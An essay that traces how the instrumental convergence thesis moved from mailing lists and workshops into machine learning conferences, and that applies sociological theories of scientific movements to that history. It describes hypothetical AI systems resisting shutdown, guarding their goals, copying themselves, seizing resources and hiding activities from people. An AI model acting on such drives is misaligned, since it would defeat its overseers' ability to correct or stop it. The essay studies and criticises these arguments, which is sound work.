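# How instrumental convergence arguments moved from futurist venues into mainstream machine learning

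## What is instrumental convergence, and what would make it mainstream?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same goals, such as survival, resources and power, because those goals are useful means to many different ends. In artificial intelligence (AI), people can use the thesis to predict how a very capable machine might behave when nobody knows exactly what it is trying to achieve. Most of the predictions are unwelcome, such as that the machine would resist people who tried to switch it off and would gather more money, energy or computing power than its task seems to need. Futurists developed the idea on mailing lists and at small conferences in the 2000s. It has since appeared at the largest machine learning conferences, in AI companies' risk policies and in government reports.

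A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Hardly anyone enjoys filing a tax return, but people with very different plans all do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most of those plans. The example comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis.

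### The chess robot

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave a clear early version of the argument in March 2008, in a talk at a workshop after the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AI with the breadth of a human mind). An earlier speaker, who discussed the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, answered that chess machines could be harmful too. He argued that unless its designers took great care, a chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

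The robot's one final goal is to play good chess, and it can't play without power. So if it can foresee what happens when someone reaches for the plug, and has some way to prevent it, doing so serves the goal. The robot doesn't need to fear death or dislike its owner. Similarly, if extra computing power would improve its chess, the robot has a reason to get it, and nothing in its goal concerns who owns the computers. The same reasoning applies to almost any other simple goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives one-line versions for other cases, such as resisting a change of goal.

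The argument has exceptions, some of which Omohundro mentioned. A machine whose final goal was to turn itself off would have no reason to guard its off switch. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, uses "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may counteract them if they can find out how. The argument also doesn't apply to the chess program on a phone, which chooses among chess moves and has no representation of the battery or the owner. Omohundro had in mind a system that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal, and in 2008 nobody had a powerful system of this kind.

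### Three claims of different strength

Later writers usually quote Bostrom's formulation. Certain instrumental values, Bostrom holds, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many possible goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by a great many agents. A lot hangs on the word "implying". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the formulation into two claims and adds a third, which anyone predicting a catastrophe needs:

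- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chances of achieving most goals, in most situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to go after those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to go after them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

For example, nearly everyone would find more money useful, which illustrates Goal Realization. Most people also do something to get it, such as going to work, which illustrates Goal Pursuit. Very few rob banks, even when they could get away with it, and even fewer try to take over the world. Thorstad argues that this is because people also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others, and will not sacrifice these for a large sum. Goal Realization is a claim about individual goals, but an agent usually has several.

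The chess robot has exactly one goal, which makes the example easy to follow but also open to an obvious objection. Goal Pursuit follows easily from Goal Realization if advanced AI systems turn out to have a single goal and nothing to weigh against it, but the inference may need much more argument if they resemble people with scruples, even unreliable ones. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires that the system keep finding more power worth having well past the point where most purposes would be satisfied, and that it accept the disempowerment of everyone else as a consequence. Bostrom makes a much milder claim about survival, that under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that place no intrinsic value on existing would still care about it "to some degree".

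Two people who accept "instrumental convergence" may therefore agree on very little. As Thorstad points out, many later writers state the thesis as Goal Realization, which is close to common sense, and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. For each text, the following sections examine which of the three claims its author makes and whether the evidence supports that claim or only a weaker one.

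### Rewards, policies and misalignment

Machine learning papers seldom contain claims about what a machine wants. The nearest equivalent comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns to act by trying things and receiving scores. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. In a long survey of the subject, Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy π, for an agent starting in state s₀, as the total reward that the agent can expect if it follows π:

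V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen. An optimal policy makes this number as high as possible. Trained systems often fall well short of this ideal.

The standard setting for such calculations is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving to each next state after each action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Chess roughly fits this description, since the position is the state, the legal moves are the actions, and a win might bring a reward of 1.

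But an ordinary MDP of chess contains no off-switch. To restate Omohundro's argument in terms of MDPs, someone has to add a "shut down" state that no action leads out of, and then work out how many reward functions have an optimal policy that goes there. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of roughly this kind. It defines "power" narrowly, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The reward function stands in for the final goal in such a paper, but people dispute whether a system trained on a reward function ends up with that reward as its goal.

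Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The mismatch can be trivial or catastrophic. Thorstad notes that a system that valued people drinking green tea very slightly too much would count as misaligned. So would one that gave every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Showing that a system is misaligned is therefore far from enough to show that it is dangerous.

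### Forums, workshops and main conferences

Anyone can post to a mailing list or open forum, and readers object afterwards. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) on how to build a benevolent AI, came out in a similar way. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it after circulating several drafts and asked for comments from "the academic and futurist communities".

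Workshops are closer to the mainstream. They usually run alongside a large conference, bring together people who already share an interest, and review submissions lightly. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, advises workshop organisers to consider abstracts of four pages or less, so that authors can show preliminary results and still submit a full version elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which models Omohundro's drives mathematically, was presented at one such workshop, on AI, ethics and society.

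In machine learning, the main conferences have much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences. They are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Several reviewers read each submission, the authors reply, and more senior researchers called area chairs weigh the reviews and replies. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, 5,290 acceptances, or about one in four, and 20,518 reviewers. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. In 2021, when Turner and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, the conference was less than half its 2025 size but about as selective, accepting 2,344 of 9,122 papers, according to the AI news site Synced (2021).

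Acceptance is hard to get, and partly a matter of chance. That same year the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of them, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed on a rerun. The second figure follows roughly from the first if each committee accepts 25 of every hundred papers and the disagreements split evenly, because each then rejects 11 or 12 of the 25 that the other accepted. An accepted paper has persuaded a few qualified readers that it deserves a place, but the rest of the field may disagree with it, or never hear of it among several thousand others.

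### Five marks of "mainstream"

An idea can become mainstream in at least five ways.

1. A standard textbook mentions it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this in the 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount, the book contains a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a problem about prime numbers, open until November 2026) might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. A mention puts an idea in front of students without committing anyone to it.
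2. A main conference accepts a paper about it, as NeurIPS did in 2021 with the work of Turner and colleagues and again in 2022 with a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli.
3. Ordinary researchers recognise it, meaning people who work on image models or optimisation, say, and have no particular stake in AI safety. Surveys are the natural evidence here, though a researcher who tells a survey that AI is risky has not thereby endorsed Goal Pursuit.
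4. AI companies use it in their policies, for instance as a reason to test whether a model resists shutdown before they release it.
5. Governments and international bodies use it in official documents.

One of these can happen without the others. Six years after the textbook mention, Benson-Tilsen and Soares still described the existing arguments as "purely philosophical", and the first of the NeurIPS papers came five years after that. In 2023 leading AI researchers signed a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened an international summit on AI's dangers. But the statement is a single sentence that gives no mechanism, so someone worried only about AI-designed viruses could have signed it. Likewise, a company may test for shutdown resistance simply because the failure would be damaging, without any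 view on how common it is among possible agents. In 2026 Thorstad complained that policy interest had outrun the argument that ought to support it.

Some influential texts have none of the five marks, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2021 report on power-seeking AI that Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Thorstad treats Carlsmith's report as a leading statement of the case.

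| Year | Step | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky describes "convergent" subgoals | Institute's own publication |
| 2003 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom write about an AI that maximises paperclips | Mailing list; academic paper |
| 2008 | Omohundro presents the basic AI drives | Specialist conference |
| 2010 | Russell and Norvig include Minsky's speculation | Textbook |
| 2012 | Bostrom names and states the thesis | Academic journal |
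| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Book |
| 2016 | Benson-Tilsen and Soares publish a formal model | Workshop |
| 2021 | Carlsmith sets out the power-seeking argument premise by premise | Grantmaker's report |
| 2021 | Turner and colleagues publish theorems on optimal policies | Main conference |
| 2022 | Turner and Tadepalli publish a sequel | Main conference |
| 2023 | Researchers sign the extinction-risk statement; Sunak convenes a summit | Public statement; government summit |
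| 2026 | Thorstad argues that leading defences do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Philosophy paper |
| 2026 | Ajeya Cotra, co-author of an inquiry into OpenAI agents that broke out of a test, cites instrumental convergence | Podcast interview |

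## How do sociologists explain the success of a new scientific idea?

Omohundro described the chess robot in 2008, and the first theorems on power-seeking reached NeurIPS in 2021. One explanation is that the argument improved in between, and that the mathematics persuaded people who had not been convinced by a talk about chess machines. But by then the argument's supporters also had more money, jobs and colleagues, and sociologists of science have a theory about that kind of change.

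In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) compare new disciplines, schools and research programmes to social movements to try to explain why they arise. A scientific/intellectual movement, or SIM, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the field. If nobody objects to a line of work, it is ordinary science and doesn't need a movement. Members of a SIM rarely march or strike. They run workshops, edit journals and sit on committees, and they mostly risk their professional reputation.

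### Four propositions and a case

Frickel's earlier book, *Chemical Consequences* (2004), is a history of one such movement. It describes how genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes, became a field in the United States. In 1941, while working on mustard gas, Charlotte Auerbach and John Robson discovered that chemicals can cause mutations. For the next 25 years, geneticists mostly used such chemicals as laboratory tools. In the late 1960s a small group began to warn that similar chemicals in food, drugs and pesticides might be damaging human heredity, and in 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. The subject index of the journal *Mutation Research* had 35 entries for chemical mutagens in 1968 and 361 in 1972, though the journal had also grown from two volumes a year to three.

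Frickel and Gross's first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with the mainstream is risky, so people need a real grievance to do it, and senior people are best able to take the risk. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, highlights the example of Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the leading American sociologist Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. The genetic toxicologists complained that biology's division into departments, and into basic and applied work, kept anyone from tackling the problem properly. They were well placed to complain, since in August 1970 about 70% of the society's 24 officers and councillors were between 40 and 55, and all those who worked in universities had tenure.

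The other three propositions concern success. A movement is more likely to succeed if conditions give it access to resources, the most basic being money and opportunities to publish. It also needs jobs for its members. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, just as Congress was becoming more interested in health and the environment. This gave radiation biologists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee a reason to look for new work. Alexander Hollaender, who had run the laboratory's biology division until 1966, stayed on as a paid organiser of symposia and other outside activities, and became the society's first president. Founding the society cost little. A foundation gave it 110 shares in an oil company, and chemical and drug companies contributed about $6,000 to its second conference. The federal government largely paid for the expensive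 things, such as laboratories and long-term research posts.

Third, a movement does better if its members have places where they can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, departments, conferences and retreats. Genetic toxicology had no university departments of its own, so the society ran training workshops. It also set its dues at ten dollars and admitted people without a degree in genetics. Membership rose from 87 in June 1969 to 452 a year later. The workshops can't explain that rise, since the first took place in the summer of 1970, and the society had meanwhile advertised in journals from *Science* to *Cancer Research*. Personal contact seems to have mattered more at the very beginning, when about forty biologists met in Maryland in September 1968 and decided to form the society.

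The last proposition is that success depends on framing, or how members present their ideas to fit the field's concerns. The geneticist James Crow warned of a possible "genetic emergency" in a 1968 article that became the movement's main text. Specialists already knew most of what was in it. Others then adapted the message for particular audiences. Matthew Meselson, writing for mutation researchers, argued that they already knew enough to run useful tests. Hollaender, hoping to draw radiation biologists into the subject, emphasised how little anyone knew. Marvin Legator pointed out that several chemicals that caused mutations also caused cancer or birth defects, which gave people who studied tumours a reason to work with geneticists.

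By the 1980s, cancer had replaced the genetic health of future generations as the field's main concern. In *Chemical consequences*, a review of the book, Allen (2005) notes that testimony and symposia on the gene pool became less frequent as worry about cancer became more common. The movement won a place for its field, but the warning that had launched the movement faded. The same could happen to instrumental convergence if, for example, machine learning researchers accepted Goal Realization but dropped Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

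### Boundary work and boundary objects

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for scientists' efforts to mark some people or questions as inside science and others as outside it. His best-known example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian Britain and drew the boundary differently depending on whom he wanted to exclude. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on observation when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when his rivals were engineers, who could claim credit for the steam engine without much help from physicists.

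The Environmental Mutagen Society drew boundaries too. Some council members wanted it to cover cancer and birth defects as well as mutations, but others feared this would dilute its focus on genetics, and the council repeatedly put off the question. The society also presented itself as an impartial source of information, although its leaders wanted stricter regulation of chemicals. According to Frickel, the impartial image helped them because industry and government scientists could join without taking sides.

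In machine learning, reviewers do boundary work when they dismiss a question as science fiction, and so do authors when they remove every mention of superintelligence from a paper to make it look like engineering.

Boundary objects, by contrast, let people work together across such lines. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in a 1989 study of the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and many of the trappers who supplied animals wanted to be paid. They could all use the same specimens, maps and standard collecting forms without agreeing on what these were for.

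A word can serve the same purpose. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, "power" is a quantity that one can calculate for a state in a Markov decision process. A reader worried about machines taking over may understand it as control over people. Readers with either meaning in mind can cite the paper, and the shared word may help the idea spread while hiding that they have accepted different claims.

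### Do better ideas win anyway?

At least one leading figure in the movement around instrumental convergence knew Frickel and Gross's theory. In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an interview on the institute's website titled *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Muehlhauser summarised the definition and all four propositions, and asked who besides sociologists might use such research. Frickel replied that the theory was still under development as a practical tool, but that its most obvious users were academics hoping to steer their own discipline towards different research.

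MIRI wanted to change the direction of AI research, which would explain its director's interest in the theory. But neither man mentions AI in the interview, and nothing in it suggests that MIRI planned anything based on the theory. Evidence of that would be something like a strategy document that cites it. Whether MIRI used the theory matters less for testing the propositions, which are about whether framing and recruitment work, regardless of where people got the idea to try them.

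Frickel also told Muehlhauser that scientists take comfort in a common and largely mistaken belief that the best new ideas drive science. In Frickel's view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances strong enough to defeat the opposition. A new idea is necessary but not sufficient. The 2005 article seems to go further. According to *R5*, it follows a school of sociology that uses social processes, not an idea's truth, to explain how people come to accept the idea as true.

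Genetic toxicology supports the milder view. The basic discovery was nearly thirty years old before anyone built a field around it, and Allen agrees that scientific knowledge would not have been enough without pressure from society. In their own histories, the scientists give more credit to accumulating data and better techniques, alongside Hollaender's leadership and public concern about the environment. Frickel calls this account "seriously incomplete", and he may be right, but the evidence must have helped. Congress could hardly have made companies test new chemicals for mutagenicity, as it did in 1976, if nobody had a usable test.

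Organisation can also help bad ideas. In the interview, Frickel's main example of a well-organised movement is climate change denial, which blocked legislation despite the evidence. If the supporters of instrumental convergence organised well, that may help explain why others accepted the thesis, but it doesn't show whether the thesis is true.

A more serious objection is that theories like this can explain any outcome after the fact. Every large field has a few dissatisfied eminent researchers, some grant money and plenty of conferences, so a historian can point to these when a movement succeeds and say there weren't enough of them when it fails. The propositions state only that success is "more likely", other things being equal, and don't specify how much money or contact is needed. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a post on the sociology blog Understanding Society, similarly argues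 that Frickel and Gross offer generalisations about favourable conditions rather than a general theory, and explain too little about how those conditions produce their effects.

Explanations based on framing are especially prone to circular reasoning, because the easiest way to tell that a message "resonated" is to see that it worked. Frickel's book tries to avoid this by using three criteria from the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford: whether a message fits familiar stories, whether it fits people's own experience, and whether they can check its claims. The warning about mutagens fit a familiar story, since it closely followed the plot of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. It didn't fit most people's experience, because hardly anyone had knowingly experienced the effects of chemical damage to inherited genes. Its claims could only partly be checked. Researchers could show that common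 chemicals caused mutations in bacteria, but they had no data showing that the human mutation rate was rising. The message succeeded anyway, and Frickel suggests that it also appealed to geneticists with an older interest in eugenics. There is decent evidence for this, as Crow and others had written in favour of a reformed eugenics. But if one can always add another reason after the event, the theory is hard to prove wrong.

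In the theory's defence, Frickel and Gross draw on failed movements as well as successful ones. *R5* adds that they think researchers can measure social ties, conditions and success, at least roughly. Frickel conceded in the interview that single case studies reveal little about movements in general, and wanted more comparisons. The history of instrumental convergence is one more case study, so it can't establish the theory, though it can provide evidence against it if researchers decide beforehand what would count as such evidence.

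### What would count against the theory here

1. *High-status complaints.* It would count against this proposition if an organised effort, with paid staff and a research programme, existed years before any leading AI researcher publicly complained about where the field was heading. It would also be awkward if eminent researchers had made the complaint decades earlier and no movement had followed. Status here has to mean status in AI, since machine learning researchers can easily ignore a famous philosopher or a rich donor.
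2. *Resources.* The proposition would be in trouble if the main conferences took up the argument before its supporters had grants, jobs and places to publish, or went on ignoring it long after they had them. General funding for AI safety is weak evidence in its favour. If other safety topics spread on the same money and instrumental convergence didn't, something besides money made the difference.
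3. *Contact with recruits.* The evidence would go against this one if most of the researchers who accepted the argument had never worked or studied with its supporters, or if laboratories that employed those supporters were no more receptive than others. Past jobs, co-authors and acknowledgements can help to settle this. The order of events matters, because people who are already convinced may choose to work with others who agree.
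4. *Framing.* This would fail if papers in the original vocabulary of drives and superintelligence did as well at the main conferences as papers in the language of reinforcement learning. To avoid circularity, one has to judge what fits the field's concerns from what researchers said before the papers came out.

The view that better evidence wins also needs a test. It would gain support if acceptance rose soon after a strong theorem or experiment, including among people with no ties to the movement and no funding at stake. It would lose support if few people changed their minds after such a result. Proofs are a difficult case because a proof is both evidence for a claim and a way of framing it for a field that respects mathematics. Looking at how people cite the proof can help separate the two effects. If they cite it for what it proves, the evidence may have persuaded them. If they cite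 it for a much broader claim, the mathematical form probably had more influence.

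## Where did the argument begin, and what did its first versions claim?

People worried about machines with the wrong purpose long before anyone claimed that machines with different purposes would behave alike. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if people can't easily interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He was warning about misalignment and didn't predict what machines with various wrong purposes would have in common.

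Minsky's machine, which turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, comes closer to instrumental convergence, because the extra computers would be just as useful for almost any other hard calculation. Yudkowsky used a version of the example in 2001, nine years before it appeared in Russell and Norvig's textbook. He presented it as something an unnamed sceptic might bring up, so it had probably been circulating for some time.

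Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists other precursors. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a very intelligent machine might recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots so that nobody could switch it off. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks, gathers resources, protects itself and fakes its own death. Good and Ryan each described one machine and didn't argue that most machines would do the same.

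### Two mailing lists

The general claim seems to have taken shape on two mailing lists. Extropians, started in 1991, attracted people who hoped that technology would let humans overcome most of their limits, including death. SL4, started by Yudkowsky in 2000, focused more narrowly on superhuman intelligence and its consequences. People who posted in these circles included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the investor Peter Thiel, and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Some had academic jobs or soon would, but nobody needed one to take part.

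It's hard to say who thought of what first, because the early Extropians subscribers agreed to keep their discussions private. Muehlhauser notes that publishing them now would require permission from everyone involved. The public archive only starts around 1996.

Members often wrote long documents, put them on a website and asked the lists for comments. On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky posted *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* to Extropians, announcing a draft of what became *Creating Friendly AI*. The draft had begun as a small part of a longer work, but took eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest. Its table of contents already included "Convergent subgoals". The finished version came out two months later, with praise on its opening pages from Goertzel and from Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology.

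### "Not a killer problem"

The passage on convergent subgoals is about three pages long and uses "supergoal" to mean a final goal. Just before it, Yudkowsky complains about people who predict that AIs will spontaneously develop some human failing, such as a hunger for power, and whose only explanation is that it is "emergent". Yudkowsky thought most of these predictions came from imagining the AI as a person. That left the question of whether any of them would still be justified without that mistake.

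Yudkowsky writes that some subgoals are convergent across many supergoals and "will pop up even if not designed". The main example is becoming more effective. Yudkowsky immediately adds that the system has reason to bring about a future containing some effective agent with the same goals, which needn't be the system itself. A stranger with identical goals, newly arrived from the star Aldebaran, would do just as well. On this view, survival and self-improvement are just simple ways to make sure that such an agent exists.

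The claim also has exceptions. A goal gives a system a reason to keep existing only if the goal needs constant attention or could be achieved more fully with it. Some goals are "once-off": nothing can undo them once they are achieved, so the system's continued existence no longer serves them. In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that such a system might then become inactive, fixate on a leftover subgoal, or act at random. A mind whose supergoal is to end itself is another exception.

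Although Yudkowsky usually distrusted mathematics, he suspected that one could prove that any specific goal system must have some subgoals that are *not* convergent. For example, a chess robot has reason to get more computing power, as most agents do, but it also has reason to study the Sicilian Defence, which helps with hardly anything else. If this didn't hold for every goal, he thought one could probably show it for the vast majority, perhaps by averaging over a population of goals. The theorems that Turner and colleagues proved eighteen years later are also about most goals rather than all of them, but they concern what the goals have in common.

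Yudkowsky concludes that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". The fact that many possible minds would pursue a subgoal doesn't give any one of them more reason to pursue it. If an AI's supergoal includes human welfare, it will rate a plan to gain power by killing people poorly, however many other minds would favour that plan. Yudkowsky even finds the idea useful. For example, designers wouldn't have to program curiosity into a Friendly AI, because it would help the AI achieve its supergoal anyway.

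On the next page, Yudkowsky adds a much more alarming example to the convergent subgoals to avoid, the conversion of human bodies into "computronium", matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. Even if converting the whole solar system brought only a tiny benefit, a system whose goals took no account of the people living there would have no reason to forgo it. He gives this as the main reason to ensure that the first superintelligence is Friendly. In Thorstad's terms, Yudkowsky asserts Goal Pursuit for "generic" goal systems, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only for very powerful systems whose designers have failed.

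In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly confident that designers could avoid the Riemann catastrophe, in which an AI takes the solar system apart to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that an AI clever enough to do this would also notice that doing so wasn't Friendly, and that if such mistakes were a serious problem, researchers would first see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory. This reasoning only covers an AI that already has roughly the right goals but miscalculates. Yudkowsky thought the catastrophe could otherwise happen only if designers made the proof itself a supergoal, which would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

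Yudkowsky later became far more pessimistic. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a page called *Instrumental Convergence*. It describes a superintelligence that hides its activities, defends its factories against human attempts to shut them down, and prevents anyone else from building a rival. The reasoning about means and ends is much the same as in 2001, but he no longer expects designers to get the goals right.

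### Goals and weather

An AI that can rewrite itself may not keep the goals it started with. On SL4 in May 2002, Goertzel doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether it would. *Re: supergoal stability* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes his message and replies to it. Goertzel thought the arguments about goal systems were no better than the plausible informal arguments people made about the stability of weather systems before Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He thought the real study of the subject would have to wait until researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

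Yudkowsky answered that a mind, unlike the weather, makes choices, and that anyone who pictures a self-improving mind drifting at random has overlooked the forces that make its changes non-random. Yudkowsky also admitted to being in a "horrible double bind" when explaining Friendly AI. Any comparison that made it easier to grasp, such as giving orders to a person or building a tool, also led people to expect behaviour that wouldn't appear unless the designers understood what produced it.

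The reply gives a reason why goals might not drift at random, but no reason to think the mind's corrections would be reliable, which is what Goertzel doubted. His doubt is also a problem for pessimists, since most later versions of the argument predict that AIs will guard whatever goals they have. If nobody can work out from first principles whether a self-modifying system will keep a benevolent goal, it's equally hard to be sure that it will keep a harmful one.

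In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Yudkowsky used the same example on a mailing list that year. The example vividly illustrates how a machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goal, but Bostrom presented it as one possible machine and didn't claim that most machines would act like it.

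### Omohundro's argument, step by step

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro thanks the researcher Carl Shulman for comments that led to several additions to the paper, but doesn't mention Yudkowsky, so Omohundro and Yudkowsky may have reached similar conclusions independently. Omohundro relied much more on economics than Yudkowsky did. The talk covered systems of any design, including neural networks and theorem provers.

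Omohundro's argument begins with self-improvement. A good move may win the chess robot one game, but a better algorithm will improve its play in every future game. A careless edit that altered its goals would do harm for just as long, so the robot has reason to study itself closely and write out its goals clearly before it changes anything. Designers might try to prevent self-modification by locking the robot out of its own code or giving it an aversion to changing itself. Omohundro expected both to fail because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. For example, it might build a separate program to run the computations it couldn't run itself.

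This step may prove less than it seems to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib later argued that an AI has some of the same reasons as people to fear building a more capable successor, since the successor may not share its goals. Omohundro had noticed this danger, but expected the robot to change itself carefully rather than not at all. The better choice depends on how well the robot can check its own edits.

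Next, Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will become rational in the economist's sense. Such an agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising this sum. Omohundro concludes that agents that don't meet these conditions can be exploited, meaning that they can lose resources and get nothing they value in return.

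Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, this person drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. Each leg looks like an improvement, but the trip uses up time and petrol and ends where it began. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis).

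Business rivals and natural predators put pressure only on the weaknesses they currently exploit. A system that can inspect its own design could look for every possible weakness and fix those worth the effort. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the website Self-Aware Systems, later described rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that gain resources and improve themselves.

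Once the system has a clear utility function, it has reason to protect it. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent would spend its future working against everything it now values. Omohundro allows three exceptions:

- A utility function may refer to itself. If it rewards time during which the stored function has the value zero, the best plan is to overwrite the stored function.
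- Storage may be expensive enough for a system to delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use.
- An agent in a conflict may benefit from acquiring a real taste for revenge and letting its enemies see it, because they will then believe its threats. This one came from Shulman.

Omohundro found Shulman's case more interesting than the other two, but set all three aside as odd. He may have dismissed the taste for revenge too quickly, since AIs that bargain with people or with each other could often gain from making their threats and promises believable.

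Self-protection and resource acquisition now get most of the attention, but they take up only two short paragraphs near the end of the talk. Omohundro used "resources" to mean space, time, free energy and matter.

Omohundro applied all this to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", unless its designers were very careful. This is a stronger form of Goal Pursuit than Yudkowsky's, and Omohundro made no exception for goals that a system can finish. The robot he described steals and breaks into computers, but nothing in the talk implies that it would permanently disempower humanity.

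### Memphis, March 2008

Omohundro had ten minutes to present all of this. The conference owed a good deal to the mailing lists, since Goertzel was one of the organisers. Ten months before it, he wrote in his 2007 *Announcement* to SL4 that non-academics were welcome, and he encouraged subscribers with university connections to print the brochure and put it up. The other organisers were Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, who chaired the conference, Pei Wang, Bruce Klein, Sidney D'Mello and Lee McCauley.

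The conference had respectable academic links. The call for papers that Klein (2007) sent to SL4 advertised the cooperation of AAAI, the main American AI society. The forty-person programme committee included Jürgen Schmidhuber, already well known for his work on neural networks, and researchers from IBM and Intel. *Taking AI to next level* (2008), a promotional notice on the blog Cyber Sapiens, says the event brought together 100 researchers, though this may have been a forecast. AGI-08's schedule shows that the main programme included talks by established figures such as John Laird, who spoke about Soar, an architecture for general intelligence. Omohundro chaired the session on reasoning and sat on a panel about future directions.

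Omohundro gave his talk on AI drives outside that programme, at a post-conference workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of general AI. AGI-08's workshop page also lists Hugo de Garis on "The Artilect War", about a conflict over whether to build godlike machines, and J. Storrs Hall on "Engineering Utopia". The organisers complained that futurist discussions didn't always take full account of the science, and wanted this one to draw on the work presented at the conference. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists Omohundro's paper among the "Workshop Papers" at the back of the printed proceedings.

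The organisers welcomed speculation about consequences but kept it apart from the technical sessions, a mild example of boundary work. The whole conference was on the edge of AI research anyway. *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, quotes Goertzel's account of the 2011 meeting, by which time attendance had passed 200 and some participants noticed less of an "out-of-the-mainstream, wild-eyed maverick feel" than in earlier years.

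### From drives to values

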